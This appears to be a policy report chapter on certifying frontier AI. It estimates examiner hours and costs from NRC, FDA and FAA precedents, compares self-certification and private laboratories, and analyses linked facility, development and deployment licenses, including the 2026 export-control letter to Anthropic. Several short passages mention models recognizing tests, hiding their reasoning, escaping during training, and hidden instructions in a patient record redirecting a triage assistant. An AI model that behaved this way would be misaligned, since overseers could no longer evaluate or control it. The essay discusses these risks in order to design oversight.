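An examiner who tests a product usually gets a finished model for a short time. With enough access, an evaluator inside the company could also see the developer's unpublished tests, the models it uses internally and never sells, and the objections that managers overruled to meet a deadline. After OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, someone on site could have asked why and checked a month later whether the repair worked.

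Embedded evaluators may also partly avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. They could read records of a model's ordinary work for the company, where there are fewer signs of a test.

But these evaluators have only the access that the companies agreed to give them, and they cannot stop a training run. An independent verification organization under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to the records and a duty to send its findings to the government. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who could report to an official with the power to block a release.

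Even resident examiners with legal authority miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on one team's trades while about 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to see its problems the way the staff do. The federal regulator of national banks therefore replaces the lead examiner at each of the largest banks every few years.

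## What each certificate would cost and which harms it could prevent

Resident examiners cost a lot because they spend all year on a single license holder. Other certificates take much less time each, but a regulator might have to issue thousands of them. A simple formula puts both kinds of work on the same basis:

L = A × h + N × s

L is the number of examiner hours the regulator needs in a year. A is the number of new certificates it considers that year, and h is the hours it takes to examine each. N is the number of certificates in force, and s is the hours of surveillance each needs in a year. Suppose a county inspects 50 new restaurants a year for 10 hours each and visits 1,000 existing ones for 3 hours each. It needs 50 × 10 + 1,000 × 3 = 3,500 hours, of which 3,000 go to surveillance.

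### How many of each object exist

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its central projection for 2030 is 235. It counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. A regulator that examined every major version would have more work.

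The number may also grow more slowly than that. Epoch AI's central projection assumes that developers release 18% more notable models each year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found fewer in 2025 than in 2024. Delays in recording new models could explain some of that drop.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that met the lower threshold of 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from 12 developers, seven of them American, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten frontier companies in the United States.

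The United States has 5,427 data centers, according to The Next Web (2026). Most run websites and business software. There is no official count of those that could train a frontier model, but few companies can afford such a facility, so a few dozen is a reasonable guess.

Chips are far more numerous. The research firm TechInsights estimates that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-center chips in 2023. Sales have grown a great deal since. But Nvidia introduces only a handful of new designs a year, so approving designs is a much smaller job than registering each chip.

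Public datasets and code are also too numerous to examine one by one. By late 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than 500,000 public datasets. GitHub, where programmers share code, had 5.58 million AI projects that year, according to Stanford HAI. Reviewing each of those projects for one hour would take almost 3,800 examiners a full year. A regulator would have to limit itself to the data and code behind frontier models.

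Nobody has counted AI deployments, and the total depends on the unit. If 500 hospitals buy the triage assistant, a regulator could count one use or 500. For scale, the FDA's whole device program received more than 21,000 submissions in fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, and AI products account for only a small share of them.

### What an examination costs

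Nuclear regulation offers some of the best cost figures, because Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a standard rate of $337 an hour, which covers support staff and overhead as well as the examiner's pay. The average examiner examines for 1,481 hours a year, after time for leave, training and administration. One examiner therefore costs about $500,000 a year, and less than half of that is pay and benefits.

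The length of a reactor review can also be estimated from the fee rule. The commission will charge at most $33.6 million to certify a completely new reactor design, or $17.0 million for companies with advanced reactors, which pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour. If both maximums include the same payments to outside contractors, the $16.6 million difference comes entirely from the $183 difference in hourly rates. Dividing $16.6 million by $183 gives about 90,700 hours of review.

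By the same method, a combined license to build and operate a reactor takes about 85,000 hours of work if the company has no earlier approvals, and 40,000 if it uses an approved site and design. A routine license to use radioactive material costs $8,200, equivalent to about 24 hours of work, and registering a device costs $900, equivalent to less than three hours.

Long reviews can still miss the main danger, as the FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX did. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that it had spent 110,000 hours certifying the plane. The FAA says that certifying a completely new aircraft usually takes five to nine years. Its Aircraft Certification Service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, according to *Certified Safe*.

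The FDA's fees fall between those for a routine license and those for a reactor. The device fees below come from *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and the drug fee from *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, both for fiscal 2027. The last column converts each fee into hours at the NRC's standard rate.

| FDA application | Fee | Hours the fee would buy at $337 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | 85 |
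| De Novo, for novel devices | $191,020 | 570 |
| Premarket approval, for high-risk devices | $636,732 | 1,900 |
| New drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 | 13,700 |

These hours are probably too low, because taxpayers also pay for FDA reviews, and user fees cover about half of the agency's budget, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The waits vary less than the fees. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) in an average of 112 days, including the time companies take to answer questions, while the median drug review took 11 months in 2022.

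Export licensing is much quicker. In the early 2020s, BIS handled roughly 40,000 license applications a year with about 600 employees. Even if those employees had done nothing else, they could have spent only about 22 hours on each application. Other departments help review the applications, but no agency has much time to investigate whether a buyer in Malaysia plans to resell its chips.

European officials expected certification of uses to be cheap. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which it priced at €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. But according to a study for the Commission, a company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Nobody has tested these estimates, because the EU has delayed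 the rules.

### Working the formula

The table below applies the formula to six objects. The numbers of certificates and hours are assumptions chosen to fit the counts and fees above. The staff and cost figures use the NRC's 1,481 hours and $337 rate.

| Object | New per year × hours | In force × surveillance hours | Total hours | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | 10 × 2,000 | 30 × 100 | 23,000 | 16 | $8 million |
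| Training facilities | 5 × 10,000 | 30 × 3,000 | 140,000 | 95 | $47 million |
| Frontier datasets | 40 × 1,000 | 60 × 50 | 43,000 | 29 | $14 million |
| Frontier models | 40 × 5,000 | 60 × 500 | 230,000 | 155 | $78 million |
| Uses | 20,000 × 100 | 60,000 × 10 | 2,600,000 | 1,760 | $876 million |
| Developers | 2 × 10,000 | 10 × 15,000 | 170,000 | 115 | $57 million |

Algorithms have no figure because nobody can say what would count as one algorithm. The 5,000 hours for a model fall between the FDA's figures for a high-risk device and a new drug. The 100 hours for a use are close to the FDA's figure for a 510(k). Each facility gets about two full-time inspectors, the number most nuclear plants have long had, and each developer gets about ten.

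Certifying uses would take more than four times as many staff as certifying the other five objects combined, even though each examination is short. The other five would need about 410 people, less than a third of the FAA's aircraft certification staff. Existing agencies would do some of the work on uses, as the FDA already does for medical devices, so not all of the $876 million would be new spending.

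The results for models depend heavily on h. If each model took as long to review as a new reactor design, the regulator would need about 2,470 people for models alone, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. Frequent updates would also require more staff. If every certified model changed once a month and each change took 100 hours to check, yearly surveillance would rise from 500 to 1,700 hours per model, and the staff from 155 to about 204.

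Certifying individual chips is practical only with automation. If registering a chip took as much work as registering a device takes the NRC, registering 3.8 million chips a year would require almost 7,000 people. If software kept the registry and inspectors spent eight hours on each of 4,000 chips, 22 people could do the job.

AI agents could run many of the tests on models and read much of the paperwork, which would lower h. But the best agents come from the companies being examined. A regulator that relied on one developer's model to examine another developer would need its own evidence that the model did the job honestly.

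### Delay, staffing and secrets

At $337 an hour, a 5,000-hour examination costs about $1.7 million, roughly 1% of the $140 million it might cost to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 operations. If a new model would earn the developer $100 million a month more than the one it replaced, each month of delay would cost about 60 times as much as the examination. People who would have benefited from the model would also have to wait for it.

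The formula gives the average workload, but applications don't arrive evenly. With 155 staff, the regulator could finish about 3.3 models a month. If eight developers applied in the same month, perhaps because one release had prompted the others, the last would wait almost two and a half months. Hiring 50% more staff would cut that wait to about six weeks and cost another $39 million a year, but Congress may be reluctant to pay for it because some examiners would have little to do in quiet months.

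Deadlines can limit delay, but they put pressure on the review. A 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed deadlines and enforce them by limiting its fees. The fee limits took effect in October 2026, before the NRC had set the deadlines. If a review goes over the limit and the applicant isn't at fault, neither the applicant nor any other company pays the difference. Some commenters on the fee rule feared that staff would avoid work likely to exceed the limit. The NRC replied that the limits would push staff to find important safety issues early. An AI regulator with a fee limit would face the same temptation to stop asking questions once a review reached the limit.

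#### Hiring examiners

Even with a budget for 155 examiners, the government may not attract enough qualified applicants. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders. It also cites a survey in which AI specialists ranked government below both universities and industry for career growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their research. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and frontier developers can offer several times that.

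Salvador thinks the shortage might be manageable. Few large models would be under review at once, academics could help with particular projects, and trusted developers could build some of the automated tests. The regulator would also see every company's private test results, so it would learn things that no single company knows. That might attract researchers who care more about the problem than the salary.

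Keeping examiners is just as important. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer employees working directly on licensing and safety in fiscal 2026, mainly because of resignations. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, even though the budget behind the rate had fallen, because overhead was spread over fewer employees. An AI regulator that lost staff could likewise become slower and more expensive.

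#### Protecting what examiners learn

Developers increasingly keep their training code, dataset sizes and model sizes secret, according to Stanford HAI. An examiner would need to see all of these, and the government has failed to protect sensitive files before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from the office that handled background checks for federal jobs.

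The regulator could reduce this risk by leaving most of the material where it is. Examiners could test a model on the developer's own computers and take away only the results, though they would need to confirm that those computers were running the right model. The regulator could also bar departing examiners, for a year or two, from working for any developer they had reviewed, although that would make examiner jobs harder to fill.

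### Whether licenses protect incumbents

In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues against OpenAI's early proposal to license the most capable models. He calls a license an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment".

Wheeler's evidence is the FCC's licensing program, which covers more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters were supposed to serve the public in return for their licenses, for example by offering diverse views. Over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of these duties. The licenses kept competitors out and made their holders rich, and the holders used their political influence to protect the licenses.

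The comparison is weaker than it looks because radio frequencies are scarce. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so a license for one has to exclude the other. An AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard, as states do with drivers. But Wheeler's account of how duties erode doesn't depend on scarcity. Ten wealthy companies that deal with the same regulator every week could weaken its standards in the same way.

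Medical device approvals suggest that small companies can get through an approval process. In fiscal 2025, small businesses submitted 51% of 510(k) applications and 81% of De Novo requests, according to the FDA. They pay a quarter of the normal fee for either. These figures leave out companies that gave up before applying, and developing a device usually costs far less than training a frontier model. Drug fees are much higher, and RAPS reported that Marty Makary, while FDA commissioner, said lowering them would reduce a barrier for small companies.

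Salvador responds to the worry about incumbents by saying the regulator could subsidize new companies, perhaps with money from fees, and give them extra help with applications. He considers the problem easy to solve, but I think this is too optimistic because money is only part of it. He notes research suggesting that companies with more products tend to get faster approvals and need less evidence. An established developer can also keep selling its old model while it waits. A startup with one model and six months of cash may not survive a four-month review, even if the review is free.

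A regulator could help by reviewing a company's first model ahead of other models and by publishing its tests, except any that work only if kept secret. It could also base yearly fees on revenue. If ten developers instead split a fixed budget equally, the smallest would pay as much as the largest, and each remaining developer's bill would rise 11% if one left.

Wheeler also warns of "pirate AI", people using freely available models without a license, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without one. The FCC finds pirate stations with vehicles that trace their signals, but a downloaded model running on a private computer gives off no signal to trace. This is a good reason to doubt that a license for frontier models would control weaker ones, but it is not much of an argument against examining the strongest models before anyone can download them.

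Wheeler would instead have a new agency set standards for the effects of all AI, whoever makes it. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off weak radio signals. The FCC limited those signals but did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. This works well for radio signals because a laboratory can measure them in an afternoon. Measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon is much harder, so a regulator that set standards for effects would still have to do the difficult part of model certification.

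### Cheaper ways to examine

#### Self-certification and recalls

Under a 1966 law, car manufacturers certify that each car meets federal safety standards and attach a label that says so. The government does not approve new models before they go on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, studies complaints and crashes, and can order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days.

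Self-certification makes h almost zero in the formula and moves the regulator's work into surveillance. If companies certified 20,000 new AI uses a year themselves and the regulator examined 5% of them for 100 hours each, it would need about 68 people, instead of the 1,350 needed to examine them all, plus others to investigate accidents.

Penalties would have to be high enough to make up for the small chance of getting caught. If a company saves $50,000 by skipping its tests and has a 5% chance of being examined, the fine has to exceed $1 million to make cheating unprofitable, and it has to be higher still if an examiner might miss the problem. The regulator could examine risky products more often, but it should also choose some products at random so that no company can count on avoiding examination.

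Recalls work best when defects are easy to trace and don't hurt many people at once. In 2014 General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its employees had known about the defect for roughly a decade, and NHTSA had considered investigating in 2007 but decided against it. The company's compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

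AI products on a developer's own servers are easier to recall than cars, since the company can switch them off in minutes. Self-certification could therefore suit a tool that sorts invoices or drafts advertisements. It is a poor fit for the triage assistant, whose errors could hurt patients before anyone noticed a pattern, and for a model that could help cause a catastrophe. It also fails for stolen or published weights, because the company can't switch off other people's copies.

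#### Accredited private laboratories

Independent private laboratories, rather than the government, usually test electrical goods. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products used at work to have approval from one of about 20 private laboratories that it recognizes. The best known, UL, began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, when faulty wiring was causing fires.

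A manufacturer pays a laboratory to test a sample of its product against a published standard. If the product passes, the manufacturer can put the laboratory's mark on it, and the laboratory later visits the factory to check that the product hasn't changed. OSHA checks the laboratories. If checking each one took 1,000 hours a year, 14 federal employees could oversee all 20. Manufacturers would still pay the laboratories to test products.

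Private laboratories can pay specialists more than the government does and add staff when demand rises. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations partly for this reason. But a laboratory needs a standard to test against. Wiring standards draw on more than a century of experience with fires and electric shocks. No comparable standard exists for frontier models, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

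A private examiner can also miss fraud. The French company PIP made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after women around the world had received the implants. Laboratories that test AI should therefore have to make unannounced visits. The regulator should also repeat some of the laboratories' tests, and could assign laboratories to developers so that developers can't choose the most lenient.

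### Which harms each certificate could prevent

A low cost doesn't justify a certificate that fails to address the harm that matters, so the table below rates each object against five harms: theft of weights, deliberate misuse by people, loss of control over a model, errors in a particular use, and secret training, which means a large training run that a developer hides from the regulator. "Strong" means that an examiner could check the usual cause of the harm directly, though some cases would still get through. "Some" means that the certificate would help but has a large gap. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence about each object, and they assume competent examiners with the power to refuse a certificate.

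| Object | Theft of weights | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control | Errors in a particular use | Secret training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little: a thief needs few chips to run a stolen model | Little: the same chip does harmless and harmful work | Little: a lock could stop a run, but someone has to notice the danger first | None: a licensed chip can still calculate a wrong dose | Some: large runs need many chips, but older and foreign chips would have no lock |
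| Training facilities | Strong: inspectors can test locks, networks and access to files | Little: most misuse happens after release | Some: isolation and shutdown drills can contain a model but can't make it safe | None: site inspectors never see the finished product | Some: bills and power use reveal large jobs, unless the developer splits them up |
| Datasets | None: clean data does nothing to protect the file | Some: filters remove dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning can restore it | Little: models can learn bad behavior from data that looks harmless | Some: a count can reveal missing groups, such as kidney patients | None: a secretive developer would not submit its data |
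| Algorithms | None: training code does not control who can copy the weights | Little: the same code can train safe and dangerous models | Little: rules could ban a few methods, such as those that teach a model to hide its reasoning | Little: examiners can read a short formula but not a neural network | None: anyone with the code and chips can run it without asking |
| Models | Little: testing a file does not guard it | Some: tests find known dangerous skills, but users invent new attacks | Some: tests can reveal bad behavior, unless the model recognizes them | Little: the examiner can't foresee every product built on the model | None: a secretive developer would not submit the model |
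| Uses | None: the theft can happen before any product exists | Little: criminals don't apply for approval | Little: a model can escape during training, before anyone puts it to use | Strong: examiners can test the actual task, users and patients | None: training comes before the use and may happen at another company |
| Developers | Strong: examiners can check staff, access and security at every site | Some: the company can watch for abuse and repair its safeguards | Some: examiners can check monitoring and shutdown, but the methods are imperfect | Little: a careful developer may know nothing about a customer's product | Some: resident examiners could notice a hidden run, but only at companies with a license |

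## Linking several certificates in one regime

No certificate in the comparison above is strong against more than one of the five harms, so a law meant to prevent both the theft and the dosing error in the invented case would need at least two. The law could require them separately or link them, so that one certificate is valid only while another is. The FDA does something similar when it refuses to approve a drug because the factory's controls are inadequate.

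### Smith's three licenses

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a chain of licenses could work. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where frontier models are trained. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of those approved centers. It would then need a deployment license before customers could use the finished model.

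Each license could have its own conditions. The data center would have to be secure. During training, the developer would limit who could reach the weights, watch for disloyal employees and test the model at regular intervals. To deploy the model, the developer would have to show that it behaved safely, fix any problems found in testing and keep monitoring it after release.

Because the data center and development licenses are linked, Microsoft could not host a frontier training run in a poorly guarded building, and OpenAI could not avoid the security rules by moving to a cheaper data center. Smith does not say whether a model trained without a development license could still get a deployment license. The law should normally prohibit this, because otherwise a developer could skip the development license and treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Models trained abroad would need another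 route to deployment, because their developers may have had no American license to apply for.

Smith also describes two simpler arrangements. In one, the developer gets a single license before development begins and keeps it by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. This reduces paperwork, but a minor breach at any stage puts the whole license at risk, and the owner of a facility the developer rents may have no duties.

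The other arrangement requires a license only for deployment but makes it depend on how the developer trained the model. A developer that expected to be refused would have a strong reason to guard its weights. If someone stole the weights anyway, refusing the license would not recover the stolen copy. A developer might also spend $140 million on training before learning that it had broken a rule. A developer that never planned to release its model could ignore the rules.

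### Hardware, creation and proliferation

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a similar division. The government would track and license both the hardware for making frontier models and the creation of the models. It would also license their proliferation, which includes publishing the weights and selling access to a model. Hardware controls could start with the chips, before they reach a data center.

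The memo *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* explains why each of these controls needs the one before it. Anyone can upload a model anonymously, so a rule against spreading models is hard to enforce unless the government knows who is creating them. It can't know that without knowing who has enough chips. The memo would therefore require a license to gather a critical mass of chips, for example more than 1,000, and require license holders to report large training runs.

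The later licenses also cover gaps in the earlier ones. A developer might train a model in several segments, each too small to need a creation license. The developer would still need a proliferation license for the finished model, because that license would apply to any sufficiently powerful model, however it was made.

#### What existing law allows

LawAI's short answer to whether the government could build this whole system under existing law is "no". Several laws could support parts of it.

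| Existing power | What the government could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | License chips and unpublished models that go to foreigners | They generally don't cover published software |
| Defense Production Act | Collect information on hardware and training and, in theory, allocate chips only to companies that meet its conditions | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
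| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Require safety tests before a model is sold across a border | It needs a declared emergency and exempts "informational materials", which might include weights |
| Conditions on federal funding | Set rules for hardware, creation and proliferation | A company can turn down the money |
| Consumer protection law | Sue a careless developer and settle for audits or deletion of a model | It works case by case, and was not designed for risks such as weapons |

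Funding conditions could affect companies beyond those that receive the funds. The government could forbid its contractors to do business with companies that break the rules, so a cloud provider with federal contracts would have to turn away a developer that broke them. LawAI calls this a novel and aggressive use of funding conditions but thinks it would probably survive in court.

None of these laws gives the government a clear, general power to refuse an American company permission to train a model in the United States with its own money. Congress would have to create that power, which is the middle link in the chain Smith describes.

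LawAI expected new uses of export controls soon. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public rulemaking. It sent one to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone in response.

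Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls at the end of June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

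For those weeks, Anthropic needed something close to a deployment license for models it had already deployed. The legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves, while the department's own position is that potential access alone does not count as a "release". The essay adds that the department could, in principle, have put the models on its control list instead.

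### Proposals from the Senate and the Center for AI Policy

In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of AI hardware, development and deployment. Their plan appears in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would report it and vet their customers, and developers would notify the government before training a frontier model. Only releasing a model would require a license. Licenses would have tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open publication and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The earlier reports would help the regulator identify who should apply.

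The bill that followed in December, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covered the same three stages but replaced the license with a power to prohibit deployment after a review. The reviewers could prohibit a model only if it posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not reduced enough. They would also check whether the developer had met the act's other requirements, including security standards for the weights. If a developer failed to meet those standards for a harmless model, the government could fine the developer but not stop the release. The bill died when that Congress ended.

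In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would require separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. According to the blogger Zvi's *RTFB* (2024), each permit would cover one collection of chips, one system to be trained, one set of weights, or one final model for a particular group of users. The holder would have to apply again after a substantial change.

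Officials judging an application for a permit to hold weights consider whether the applicant would limit access to people with the proper permits, a link that Smith's scheme lacks. This would give a cloud company a reason to ask a customer for a permit before storing or running the customer's copy of a frontier model, which could make a stolen copy harder to use.

The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version adds a role for private auditors. Developers would need validation from these independent auditors before they could get a deployment permit, but developers that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt.

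### The invented case under linked permits

Smith's chain ends when the developer releases its model, so it needs one more permit to cover the triage assistant. The full sequence might look like this:

| Order | Applicant | Permit | What must be in place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data center's owner | Facility license | Nothing |
| 2 | The developer | Development license | A licensed facility, named in the application |
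| 3 | The developer | Deployment license | A development license, and a report on any thefts or escapes |
| 4 | The startup | FDA authorization for the triage assistant | A deployment license that allows medical products |

After the theft, the regulator would have to find out how the thief got in. If the weak point was the building's network, the regulator would suspend the facility license. The developer would keep its development license but could not use it until it moved to another licensed site. If the thief used the password of one of the developer's employees, the regulator would suspend the development license instead, and the data center could keep serving other customers.

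The regulator should also delay the planned release until it knows the cause of the theft. A delay can't recover the stolen copy, but releasing the model would put its weights on many more servers, and a thief who still had a way in could attack those too.

Once the FDA learned of the dosing error, it would suspend the assistant's dosing feature. It could leave the triage ranking on if that still worked. The other permits would stay in force, because none of them covered dosing. The FDA should still warn other companies with medical products built on the same model, in case the model contributed to the error.

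Automatic suspensions could do more harm than the original fault. Suppose someone discovers a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, and the regulator suspends its deployment license. Every hospital would lose the triage assistant, even though nurses can't use it that way. The law should therefore require each permit to list the earlier findings it relies on. The FDA's authorization might rely on the model staying unchanged and the startup's access staying secure, but not on the model being unable to help with cyberattacks. The assistant could then keep running while the regulator stopped sales to the public.

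### Duplicate tests

Linked permits can make two reviewers do the same work. The facility inspector and the examiner for the development license might both check who can read the weights. The deployment reviewer and the FDA might both test whether instructions hidden in a document can take control of the model. If 1,000 of the 5,000 hours estimated earlier for each model repeated another office's work, reviewing 40 models a year would waste 40,000 hours. That would occupy 27 examiners and cost about $13.5 million.

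The usual remedy is for one reviewer to accept another's findings. Since 2019 the FDA has been able to rely on drug factory inspections by any EU country's regulator instead of sending its own inspectors. An AI reviewer could do the same if the earlier test covered the same weights and safeguards, and the reviewer could see the raw results and repeat a sample of the test.

Accepting another reviewer's findings also spreads that reviewer's mistakes. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and after the crashes the European agency insisted on its own review before the plane could return to service. If two reviewers each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. If the second copies the first, both will miss it one time in five. Reviewers should therefore share routine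 checks but repeat the tests for the worst dangers.

### Gaps between reviewers

The opposite fault, a gap between reviews, is harder to see because each office's file looks complete. The deployment reviewer might skip drug doses because the FDA handles medicine. The FDA might skip hidden instructions because it assumes the deployment reviewer has tested for them. A sentence in a patient's record could then change the assistant's advice on doses, and neither office would have tested for that.

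This happened with the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. The public inquiry found that each company involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe.

The remedy is to name one lead reviewer. It would list each hazard and the office responsible for testing it, and would not treat an application as complete until every hazard had an office assigned. Romney's bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to lead the work of several agencies. Eight named agencies, including the health department, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. Smith considers giving licensing to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

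By contrast, the June 2026 order to Anthropic had no interagency review. A Commerce Department official told a House committee that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). One office can act faster alone, but other agencies then have no chance to point out what it missed.

A lead reviewer can also overlook a hazard, so it should have the offices test the finished product together at least once and should not be able to overrule a specialist agency that refuses a permit.

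### One late permit

Each additional permit is another chance for delay. If four reviewers each have an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, all four will do so only about 66% of the time. A delay in the middle of training is especially expensive. A developer renting 32,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1.5 million a day while they sit idle.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity already stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application that the holder filed on time. A data center that applied on time would not have to stop a training run because its inspection was late.

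A deadline helps with new permits, but several deadlines in a row can still add up to a long wait. Romney's bill allowed 90 days for a review, 90 for a second review and 90 for an appeal to the Commerce Secretary. A developer that used all three could wait about nine months for a final answer, by which time its model might be out of date.

Reviewers can save more time by working in parallel. Inspectors could license a facility while the developer prepared its training plan, and deployment reviewers could try their tests on unfinished versions of the model. The lead reviewer could set one timetable for everyone, an approach Congress adopted for environmental reviews in 2023. When a project such as a pipeline needs approval from several federal agencies, a lead agency sets the schedule, and the company can go to court if an agency misses a deadline.

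The law must also specify what happens if a reviewer is late anyway. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork, but an indefinite wait would punish it for the government's delay. The lead reviewer could instead issue a limited permit based on the completed reviews. If only the hacking tests were late, for example, the developer could give supervised access to the startup, which could then begin testing doses on patients with kidney failure.
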